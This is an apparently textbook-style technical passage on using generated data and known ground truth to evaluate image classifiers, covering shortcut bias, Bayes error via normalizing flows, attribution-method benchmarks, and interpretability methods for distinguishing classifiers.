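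Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* to understand results on brain scans. They had found that averaging a scan's many slices worked about as well as elaborate methods that learn which slices matter. They generated artificial scans of 20 to 60 slices, each slice a list of 768 random numbers with mean 0. In half of the scans, the first number instead has a mean of 0.5 in a block of 12 neighbouring slices.

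A single slice gives almost no information about the label. Summing the first number of each of the 12 slices in the block separates the two kinds of scan by $0.5\sqrt{12} \approx 1.7$ standard deviations. Summing over all the slices of a 40-slice scan separates them by only 0.95 standard deviations, because the other 28 slices add just noise. The best classifier isn't given the block's location, so it must weigh every possible location.

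Harvey and colleagues measured each classifier by the probability that it scores a random positive scan higher than a random negative one. After training on 10,000 scans, the elaborate methods barely outperformed averaging, and all of them fell at least 0.04 short of the optimum. With the real scans alone, the similar scores could have meant that averaging was already close to the best possible. The artificial scans show that the elaborate methods can miss a pattern of this kind when it is present, but not that real scans contain one.

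### How much use of a shortcut is too much

The best possible classifier also provides a baseline for how much a model should rely on each cue. If two cues both carry information about the label, the best classifier uses both, so some reliance on the weaker one is justified. Researchers usually compare cues with each other instead. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), for example, defines a shortcut by how a model performs on images where two cues conflict.

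*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures the excess. Its generator first picks a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It then draws two numbers, the intended cue $z_c$ and the shortcut $z_s$, from normal distributions with means $y\mu_c$ and $y\mu_s$ and standard deviation 1. Within each class, the two cues have a correlation of $\sigma$. Neither cue defines the label, so "intended" means only that $z_c$ is the more reliable cue.

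The *predictivity* of a cue is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the sign of that cue. It equals $\Phi(\mu)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\mu$. A predictivity of 0.90 for the intended cue requires $\mu_c \approx 1.28$, and 0.85 for the shortcut requires $\mu_s \approx 1.04$.

The Bayes-optimal classifier answers $+1$ when $w_c z_c + w_s z_s$ is positive, with weights in the proportion

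$$w_c : w_s = (\mu_c - \sigma\mu_s) : (\mu_s - \sigma\mu_c).$$

With $\sigma = 0.6$, the value that Hermann and colleagues used in their main experiments, the weights stand at about 0.66 to 0.27. The accuracy of this classifier is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mu_c^2 + \mu_s^2 - 2\sigma\mu_c\mu_s}{1-\sigma^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(1.32) \approx 90.7\%,$$

compared with 90% for the intended cue alone. A classifier that ignored the shortcut entirely would be slightly worse than the best one.

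The optimal weight of the shortcut falls quickly as the shortcut becomes less predictive. The weight reaches zero at a predictivity of about 0.78, although the shortcut alone would still give the right answer 78% of the time. Below that, the weight is negative because the shortcut is then most useful for cancelling the noise it shares with the better cue.

#### Measuring the excess

To measure a classifier's use of the two cues, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. Let $A_s$ be the share of answers that match the sign of the shortcut, and $A_c$ the share that match the sign of the intended cue. For a classifier that matches each at least half the time, their measure comes to

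$$\text{reliance} = 2\,(A_s - A_c).$$

A classifier's reliance is $+1$ if it uses only the shortcut and $-1$ if it uses only the intended cue. (The paper's formula gives this range only if the classifier's two answers are coded as 0 and 1, not as $-1$ and $+1$.) The *shortcut bias* is the trained network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

In the example, the optimal classifier matches the intended cue on about 92% of the grid and the shortcut on about 58%, so its reliance is $-0.67$. A network that used the two cues equally would have a reliance of 0 and a shortcut bias of 0.67. On the conflict test, that network would appear to have no preference, yet it uses the shortcut far more than the optimal classifier does.

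#### Availability

Hermann and colleagues then varied each cue's *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. The generator multiplies each of the cues $z_s$ and $z_c$ by an amplification factor, spreads it over 100 input numbers in a random direction, and adds the two results to form the network's input. Amplifying the shortcut by a factor of 64 doesn't change the optimal classifier's predictions, because that classifier divides the corresponding weight by 64. If the trained network's reliance on the shortcut changes, the cause must be the network or its training.

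When both cues had a predictivity of 0.90, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the intended cue. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times and had a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a bias. This held for ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and for tanh units, which squeeze values into the range from $-1$ to $1$.

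They also derived a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both cues' amplification, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and $\mu$. In the example, the ReLU network would become more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeded the intended cue's by a factor of $1.28/1.04 \approx 1.24$. The derivation approximates the ReLU network's behaviour with a quadratic and assumes that the images of each class vary very little. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias but not that it will be large enough to notice.

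The assumption of little variation matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that linear networks can also favour a shortcut if it dominates the training set. In their simplest case, the training data form clusters in unrelated directions. The trained network gives the direction of a cluster a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi m}{v + \pi m^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m$ the distance of its centre from the origin, and $v$ the average variance within clusters. With $m = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.90 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With $v = 0$, both get a weight of 1, and the imbalance has no effect.

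This is consistent with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias. The weights that Lim and colleagues derive minimise average squared error on the training distribution, so they are the best a linear network can do with those data. Hermann and colleagues count reliance on the shortcut as bias only when it exceeds the optimum. A developer who expects the shortcut to disappear after training has reason to worry about both the optimal reliance and any excess.

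Non-linear units may make some bias likely, but its direction also depends on the exact form of the units. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments on images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph, both of which predict the label. A network with ReLU units relied mostly on the digit. Replacing the ReLU with other functions learned for the purpose shifted the preference towards either the digit or the photograph.

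#### Larger objects

Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with images that resemble the running example, each containing a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut sets the colour of the circle, and the intended cue sets the colour of the square. They kept the two cues equally predictive and enlarged the circle to as much as five times its original area of 400 pixels. The shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 rose with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times its original area, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when that was the less predictive cue.

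The effect also appeared with photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the background was the shortcut. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey each raised accuracy on conflict images. These changes affect how much of the image each cue occupies or how prominent it is, so the results fit the idea of availability.

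### Exact posteriors for realistic images

Nobody knows the posterior for a real photograph. Some methods estimate the Bayes error of real data from samples. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead use normalizing flows, the invertible networks described earlier, to calculate the exact Bayes error of an artificial distribution that resembles the data.

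Their flow represents each class as a normal distribution with its own centre $\mu_j$ but the same spread as the others. A single invertible network $T$ turns a point $z$ from one of these distributions into an image $x = T(z)$. The density of the image for class $j$ is

$$p_j(x) = \frac{q_j(z)}{|\det J_T(z)|},$$

where $q_j$ is the normal density of class $j$, and the denominator measures how much $T$ stretches space around $z$. Because the denominator is the same for every class, it cancels in Bayes' rule. The posterior of the image is therefore the posterior of the point that produced it, and the Bayes error of the images equals that of the normal distributions. Amplifying a cue leaves the optimal accuracy unchanged for the same reason: it rearranges the input without losing information.

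For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is $1 - \Phi(d/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the class centres in standard deviations. With more classes there is no such formula, but Theisen and colleagues calculate the error accurately by numerical integration.

Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by multiplying the spread by a temperature $\tau$. With two classes, the Bayes error becomes $1 - \Phi(d/2\tau)$. If $d = 4$, it is 2.3% at $\tau = 1$ and 15.9% at $\tau = 2$. Theisen and colleagues used this method to generate versions of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, at several levels of difficulty. A large convolutional network trained on 60,000 of these images came close to the Bayes error when $\tau$ was below 0.5, but the gap grew when $\tau$ was above 1.

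#### Animal faces

Khorasani and colleagues used a newer flow to apply the idea to larger images. They report a Bayes error of 0.23% and an average entropy of 0.012 nats for pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. For 64-by-64-pixel images in ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the figures are 4.03% and 0.10 nats.

Khorasani and colleagues trained five networks on 50,000 generated animal faces. The error rates ranged from 1.97% for the convolutional network ConvNeXt to 3.02% for a vision transformer, or 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points above the Bayes error. Even ConvNeXt made more than eight times as many errors as the best possible classifier. They write that longer training closes the gap, but give no figures.

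They also measured how the KL divergence, given here in nats, changes with the number of training images.

| Training images | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Vision transformer | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The transformer started ahead but hardly improved, while ResNet-18 reduced its divergence about sixfold. Neither network was pretrained on other images, and transformers usually need pretraining to do well.

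Khorasani and colleagues describe the decline as a power law, in which the divergence is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ for $N$ training images. The table implies an exponent of

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.160/0.026)}{\ln(40{,}000/100)} \approx 0.30$$

for ResNet-18. For the deeper ResNet-50, however, the paper quotes an exponent of 0.039. At that rate, 400 times as many images would reduce the divergence by only 21%, compared with 84% in the table. The paper does not explain why two networks of the same family should differ so much, so neither exponent is a reliable guide to how fast such networks learn.

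The table also conflicts with the paper's claim that the two networks reach a similar total loss. The total is the entropy plus the divergence, so with 40,000 images it should be about 0.038 nats for ResNet-18 and 0.129 for the transformer. The entropy accounts for less than a third of ResNet-18's loss, so unavoidable uncertainty is too small to hide the network's progress on the animal faces, though it could on a task with more ambiguous images.

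### What "exact" means when the flow defines the world

Khorasani and colleagues call their posteriors exact with respect to an "oracle world", which is defined by the densities the flows learned, the processing applied to the images, and the share of each class. Changing any of these changes the correct posteriors. For example, if cats became twice as common, the same ambiguous face would be more likely to be a cat.

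According to their appendix, they calculated the posteriors for the animal faces with a "smoothing temperature" of 500, which complicates the claim for those images. This temperature differs from that of Theisen and colleagues, which changes the images themselves. The paper gives no formula, but such a temperature normally divides the logarithms of the densities. A 256 by 256 pixel image with three colour channels contains 196,608 numbers, so these logarithms can differ enormously between classes. Suppose that the classes are equally common and the log density is 1,000 nats higher for cat than for dog. Bayes' rule then makes "cat" practically certain, with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1000})$. After division by 500, the difference is only 2 nats, and the probability falls to $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$.

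The smoothed probabilities are still exact if the designer draws each label from them, as Schmarje and colleagues did with their ellipses, but not if each image keeps the label of the flow that generated it. The most probable class is the same in both cases, so the best classifier's predictions do not change, but the entropy and the KL divergence do. If the reported Bayes error of 0.23% comes from the smoothed probabilities, it is too high for images that keep their original labels.

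Even without smoothing, the exact Bayes error of a flow is not the Bayes error of the images it learned from. For eleven datasets, Theisen and colleagues compared the flow's Bayes error with the lowest error rate reported on the real images. In six of them, the reported error rate was lower. Most of these differences were small, but on CIFAR-10 the flow had a Bayes error of 2.46%, while the best classifier misclassified only 0.3% of the real test images. No classifier can beat the Bayes error of its own task by that much on 10,000 images, so the flow's classes must overlap more than the real ones. Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flow had too few training images to learn the distribution well.

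## Checking explanation methods against a known rule

Error rates and conflict tests describe a network's behaviour over many images. Developers often also want to know why a network gave a particular answer for one image, and they use attribution methods to find out. These methods can be wrong. A generated task can expose their errors, but only if the designer knows which rule the network follows. The oracle implements only the task's rule, which may differ from the network's.

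### What an attribution method returns

An attribution method takes a trained network and an image, and returns a number for every pixel. Developers usually display these numbers as a heatmap. The simplest method uses the gradient. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, pixel $i$ gets the value

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. *Integrated gradients* compares the image with a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, and averages the gradients along the straight line between them:

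$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These values add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, so the method divides the difference in score among the pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP instead use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. They hide random groups of neighbouring pixels, record how the output changes, and fit a weighted sum to the results.

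The methods often give different explanations for the same image, and with a photograph we can't tell which is right. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise X-rays with tumours by a small cross at the bottom. A heatmap that highlights the cross is correct, but a doctor who expects it to highlight the tumour will think it is bad. Outlining the object by hand does not help either, because if a bird species appears only in front of trees, the network may be using the trees.

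### Masks from the generator

A generator can track which object each pixel belongs to, so it can output a *mask* of the pixels in the object that decides the label. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, did this with the CLEVR scenes of simple solids. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program that computes the answer also identifies the sphere, whose pixels form the mask. They generated 10,000 images and 39,761 questions of this kind.

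They score a heatmap in two ways. If $G$ is the set of pixels in the mask and the values $R_p$ are non-negative, the *mass accuracy* is the share of the total that falls inside the mask,

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}.$$

The *rank accuracy* is the share of the *K* highest-valued pixels that lie inside the mask, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has a mass accuracy equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. For a 300-pixel shape on the running example's 64 by 64 canvas, that is 7.3%.

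Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on a network that answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. The average mass accuracy was 0.85 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it at each neuron in proportion to the inputs' contributions. It was 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for the plain gradient. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the same benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline close to the colour of the CLEVR background, but 0.27 with a black baseline.

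Integrated gradients gives a pixel the value zero if it has the same colour as the baseline, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. The canvas in the running example is plain grey, so a baseline of the same grey would give every background pixel zero. Integrated gradients would then get perfect mass accuracy even for an untrained network. A test of attribution methods therefore needs a varied background.

### The task's rule and the network's rule

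A mask shows which pixels decide the label, while a heatmap is supposed to show which pixels decided the network's answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes this distinction between ground truth about the process that generated the data and ground truth about the model's behaviour. The two match only if the network has learned the labelling rule.

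In a variation of the running example, the shapes are grey and the colour appears in a separate patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner. Shape still determines the label. In training, circles always come with a red patch, squares with a blue one and triangles with a green one, and the network learns to use only the patch. For an image with a circle of 300 pixels and a blue patch, it predicts "square".

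Suppose method A puts 90% of its total on the patch and 3% on the circle, which accurately describes the network. Method B highlights the largest object regardless of the network, so it puts 80% on the circle.

| | Mass accuracy with the shape mask | Mass accuracy with the patch mask |
|---|---|---|
| Method A (accurate) | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Method B (highlights the largest object) | 0.80 | below 0.20 |

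The useless method scores far higher against the shape mask than the accurate one, which scores even lower than a uniform heatmap. A conflict test would show that this network relies on colour, and the designer could then use the patch mask instead.

The original running example has the opposite error. The colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so no heatmap can show which of the two the network relies on. A heatmap that highlights those pixels gets a full score against a mask of them, whichever one the network uses.

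Even when a network has learned the task, it can be unclear which mask to use. For more complex CLEVR questions, such as how many objects are the same size as a brown sphere, Arras and colleagues had to define three different masks. The sphere is clearly relevant, but whether the objects of other sizes are relevant depends on how the network computes the answer.

Researchers have tried to close the gap between the two rules by designing data that leave the network only one usable rule, building the network by hand, and removing parts of the image to measure their effect.

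### Leaving the network only one rule

Domeniconi and colleagues generated images of circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, which gives six classes. They gave each shape a random colour, rotation, size and position on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not occur in training. A classifier that used only the background, colour or position would be right about one time in six. Their four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they conclude that the networks use the shape and that the shape's mask is the correct explanation.

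They used the task mainly to check methods of scoring heatmaps without a mask, the only kind available for photographs. A common one, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A heatmap of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. Another method, ROAD, compares the effect of removing the most important pixels with that of removing the least important ones.

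Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods on the four networks and measured how well each score correlated with the heatmap's similarity to the mask. Average Drop had the weakest correlation. Their own score, ARCC, which combines ROAD with two measures of how compact and how stable the heatmap is, had the strongest. On another generated dataset, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well.

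High accuracy shows that a network uses the shape, but not which part of it. The network might recognise a square by its corners alone. The similarity measure is the cosine between heatmap and mask, and a heatmap that evenly highlights a fraction $q$ of the mask and nothing else has a cosine of $\sqrt{q}$. A correct heatmap of the corners that covers a quarter of the square would therefore score 0.5, as would a heatmap that evenly covers the whole square and three times as much background. The first would have a mass accuracy of 1 and the second 0.25, so mass accuracy is the safer measure when the network may be using only part of the object.

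The approach also depends on the network reaching high accuracy. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of shapes and dinosaurs in front of textures. When the backgrounds were unrelated to the label, integrated gradients put 95% of its total attribution inside the foreground mask for a convolutional network and 68% for a vision transformer. When the backgrounds helped to predict the label, the shares fell to 53% and 49%. The lower shares don't necessarily mean that the heatmaps got worse, since the networks had reason to use the background.

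The gap between the two networks on unrelated backgrounds is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends more freely to distant parts of the image. But the transformer's test accuracy was only 82%, so it may have relied on accidental patterns in the training backgrounds. The explanation method may also have misrepresented the transformer, and we can't tell from the mask which of these possibilities is correct.

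### Building the network by hand

A network's rule is known exactly if the designer sets its weights instead of training them. The main part of XAI-Units consists of such networks, each of which performs one simple operation on a short list of numbers. Lee and colleagues compare them to unit tests, which programmers use to check one function at a time.

One of these operations is cancellation, in which one input switches off the effect of another. A minimal version is the unit

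$$f(x, c) = \max(0,\; x - 10c),$$

where $x$ is between 0 and 10 and $c$ is 0 or 1. For $x = 3$ and $c = 1$ the output is 0. Changing $c$ to 0 would raise it to 3, so $c$ clearly matters. But the gradient is zero for both inputs, because the unit is switched off and small changes have no effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero fails too, since the unit is off along the whole line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$.

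In the cancellation test, integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175. Shapley value sampling, which averages the effect of adding each input over many random orders, had an error of 0.055. KernelSHAP, which approximates the same quantity with a weighted sum, had an error of 0.470. Nearly all the methods were perfect on a network that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

Tests on the hand-built networks also revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. This amount cancels out when the scores are converted into probabilities, so these inputs have no influence and should get no attribution. On this network, Captum's version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation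 step that Captum applied in the wrong place. Applying the step to the class scores, as DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended, reduced the error to zero. The faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on a trained network, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed without the hand-built one.

Hand-built networks, however, are unlike trained ones. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.060 on networks trained to perform the cancellation task, about a third of its error on the hand-built ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which rarely all switch off together. A method's failure on a hand-built network therefore proves that the method can fail, but not that it often does. Setting weights by hand is also much harder for a network that recognises shapes in images, and the image networks in XAI-Units are all trained.

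### Removing parts of the image

The remaining approach measures the network's rule instead of assuming it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated 50,500 images of cartoon birds from 50 invented species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. The generator can redraw a bird without its beak and fill the gap with the true background. The importance of part $S_j$ is the resulting drop in the network's output,

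$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without the part. An attribution method should give each part a total in proportion to $g_j$.

In the example with the coloured patch, suppose the network gives "square" a probability of 0.98. The probability falls to 0.34 without the patch and to 0.97 without the circle. The importances are therefore 0.64 for the patch and 0.01 for the circle, so method A is now marked right and method B wrong. This check works even if the network is inaccurate.

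A network may react strangely to birds without beaks if it has never seen any, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training set. Doing the same with the coloured patch would change the network under study, because training images without the patch can be classified only by shape and could lead the network to learn shape.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the approach to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. They reduced the set to 47 species because some differed only in colour. The table shows how well four attribution methods agreed with the measured importances. Overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two values at each pixel, and is 1 for a perfect match. The ranking score is roughly the probability that an important pixel gets a higher value than a random one, so guessing gives 0.5. The KL divergence is 0 for a perfect match.

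| Method | Overlap | Ranking score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME scores worst of the four methods on overlap but best on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into regions, which separates the bird from the blank background. This raises their ranking scores even if they do not identify the right part of the bird. A plain background makes certain methods look better than they are, as with integrated gradients on a grey canvas.

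They also tested a network with three numerical inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Here the plain gradient had an almost perfect overlap of 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients and 0.560 for LIME. But they had measured the importance of an input by lowering it by a single step, and

$$f(x) - f(x - 0.01) \approx 0.01 \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The reference values were thus almost the gradient itself, so the gradient was bound to score best. Setting each input to zero instead would have produced reference values that measured something different. Measuring importance by intervention requires choosing what to change and by how much, and this choice can determine which method scores best.

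Removing one part at a time also overlooks parts that can replace each other. Suppose a network recognises a species by either its beak or its tail. It assigns the species a probability of 0.98 for the whole bird, 0.97 without one of the two parts and 0.02 without both. Each part then has an importance of only 0.01. The designer can find such cases by also removing pairs of parts.

### Training a network to give better explanations

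Some developers use attribution methods during training as well as afterwards. In *explanation-guided learning*, they add a term to the loss that penalises the network when its heatmap differs from a mask drawn by a person:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{explanation loss}.$$

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether a network whose heatmap lies on the object also bases its answer on the object. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the garment, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

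The experiments measured the network's accuracy on images where the shortcut was random, and on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. One method penalised attribution outside the garment, and another aligned the heatmap with the mask. These two methods raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A third method used the mask to train the network on garments with everything else removed, without using the heatmap. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network rely more on the garment, but improved the heatmaps less than the other two did.

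Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ for each setting by accuracy on the images with random shortcuts. They report the accuracy gains on those same images, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. This makes the 1.6 points look even weaker as evidence that better heatmaps lead to better behaviour.

The tint was the hardest shortcut to remove because it also covers the garment. Masking the background leaves the garment tinted, and a heatmap that highlights the garment doesn't show whether the classifier used the tint or the garment's shape.

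In one case with the corner square, a combination of all the methods seemed to succeed. Accuracy rose, the network relied more on the garment, and the heatmaps moved onto it. But when the researchers removed pixels in the order of importance given by the heatmaps, the heatmaps predicted the network's reactions less well than before. They conclude that the training had shifted the heatmaps towards the garment more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. A developer who looked only at the heatmaps would have overestimated the improvement.

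### Choosing among written rules

A heatmap shows which part of an image affects a network's answer, but not whether the network responds to the presence or absence of something there. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which explains a classifier's answer by choosing from a list of rules written by experts. FLUENT trains a separate detector for each concept in the rules, then picks the rule that best fits the detected concepts and the classifier's label, allowing for how often the detectors and the classifier are wrong.

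The generated test for FLUENT has three classes and 16 concepts, each an abstract pattern with an invented name. Every class has two rules. One rule for the class "Kallow" requires either an Alorn or a Vornex, either a Frib or a Voop, and none of four other patterns. Exactly one of the six rules holds for each image, so the oracle can check whether FLUENT chose the right one. With the best of 12 pretrained networks, it did so for 96.7% of 300 images.

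Label accuracy poorly predicted how often FLUENT chose the right rule. Two versions of the network ConvNeXt V2 both classified more than 94% of the images correctly, but FLUENT chose the right rule for 93.7% of images with the first version and 54.0% with the second. Guessing between the two rules for a known class would be right about half the time. The difference came from the detectors, whose accuracy averaged 93.3% with the first version and 56.9% with the second.

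The oracle in this test identifies the rule an image satisfies, but not the rule the classifier used. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, and one of their results supports this. A ResNet-50 classified only 39.0% of the images correctly, while the rules chosen for it implied the right class for 85.3%. When a rule implies the right class for an image the classifier got wrong, it can't describe how the classifier reached its answer. Mirhaji and colleagues did not check whether the classifiers used clues in the backgrounds.

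### Classifiers that agree on every available image

Removing parts and drawing conflict images both require inputs on which different rules lead to different outputs. Sometimes nobody has such inputs, or nobody can label them. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned this situation into a model problem. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are *behaviourally identical* on a distribution $D_a$ if

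$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim D_a.$$

One of the two classifiers follows the intended rule and the other does not, and they differ on a wider distribution $D$. The investigator must find out which is which using only images from $D_a$ and the classifiers' internal activity. In an easier version, the investigator also gets inputs on which the two disagree, but not the correct labels.

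The diagonal design is a simple case, because a network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape agree on all its images. Attribution methods will not distinguish the two networks, since both heatmaps should highlight the same pixels. An investigator who can't generate an image where colour and shape point to different labels, such as a blue circle, has to look inside the networks to find out which feature each one uses.

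Marks describes a text experiment in which this worked. He and his colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activity of a small language model to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62%.

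To detect this without the balanced set, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers and looked at the texts that activated each one. Some responded to words such as "nursing" and others to female names. They judged that 55 of the 67 concerned gender. Switching these off raised accuracy on profession to 89%, and then retraining the final layer on the original biographies raised it to 93%, as high as training on balanced data.

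The experiment involved judging only one classifier instead of two, which Marks thinks makes the task harder, if anything. A commenter raised a more serious objection. The autoencoders were trained on a large general collection of text, which includes female professors and male nurses, so the interpretation of the features may have depended on examples that the problem is supposed to exclude. Marks replied that the original biographies would probably have been enough, since a feature that responds only to female pronouns is easy to recognise. He conceded that the biographies could not strictly rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses.

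*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* argues that if a problem is easy to elicit and detect in a model's behaviour, methods based on internals are unlikely to beat ordinary training. A designer who can draw blue circles should therefore simply test or train the network on them. The designer can also use blue circles to evaluate an investigator's method, by giving the investigator only the diagonal images and checking the conclusion against the withheld blue circles.

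A method that succeeds on colour and shape could still fail on harder cases. Marks gives the example of two classifiers that label statements true or false, one by what is true as far as the model can tell and the other by what intelligent people would believe. The two agree on statements that people can judge reliably. Marks expects his method to fail on this pair, because a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to intelligent people" would respond to the same examples, and telling the features apart could be as hard as telling the classifiers apart.

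## Checking the assumptions of a method one at a time

Marks's method can distinguish two classifiers only if the network represents their rules by separate features. Most methods for training, explaining or evaluating classifiers depend on some assumption of this kind, and researchers often cannot check it with photographs. With a generator, the designer can make an assumption true and then false while keeping everything else the same.

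### The procedure

1. List everything the method assumes about the data, including assumptions that appear only in its loss function or its code.
2. Build a task where all of them hold.
3. Run the method on this task and confirm that it works.
4. Break one assumption by degrees, leave the others intact, and record how the score changes.

If the method fails at step 3, broken assumptions can't be the reason. The theory may be wrong, the code may contain a bug, or the designer may have used too little data or unsuitable settings. Training the same network with the true answers as labels helps narrow down the cause. If that works, the images contain the necessary information and the network can extract it, so the problem lies in what the method optimises or how well it optimises it.

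If the method passes step 3 and fails during step 4, it depends on the assumption, and the point of failure shows how large a violation it tolerates. The designer should check that the task has not become harder for every method, for example by tracking the best possible score. If the method never fails, the assumption may be unnecessary, or the designer may not have violated it enough.

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes ARA, a system that automates a version of this check for studies of cause and effect. ARA uses language models to plan a study and write its analysis code. A typical assumption in such a study is that two groups would have changed in the same way if neither had received the treatment. To test the code, ARA generates one dataset where the study's assumptions hold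 and up to three with planted violations. The code has to recover the known effect from the first dataset and report the violations in the others.

On 33 real research questions, each asked in an explicit and a vague version, ARA's estimates did not consistently match the reference values better than those of a language model that wrote the code in one attempt. ARA never gave an effect the wrong sign, but the single-attempt model did so only once, and ARA more often failed to produce a confidence interval. Some of ARA's final scripts never passed the tests, because the system stops after 12 rounds of repairs. Tests like these also can't detect violations of assumptions that are missing from the list.

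### Learning both rules at once

In the diagonal design, the labelled images do not show whether colour or shape is the intended cue. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes learning both rules and choosing between them afterwards. Its method, DivDis, needs labelled images in which the cues agree and unlabelled images in which they sometimes conflict.

DivDis uses a network with one shared body and two or more output layers, called heads, each of which is a classifier. It trains the heads $f_1, f_2, \dots$ to minimise

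$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled images. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one head's answer gives no clue to the other's. $R$ penalises a head whose mix of labels differs from the expected one, so that no head gives every image the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are hyperparameters. Lee and colleagues minimised mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another head uses the same cue.

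To choose a head, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the running example, labeling one blue circle could be enough.

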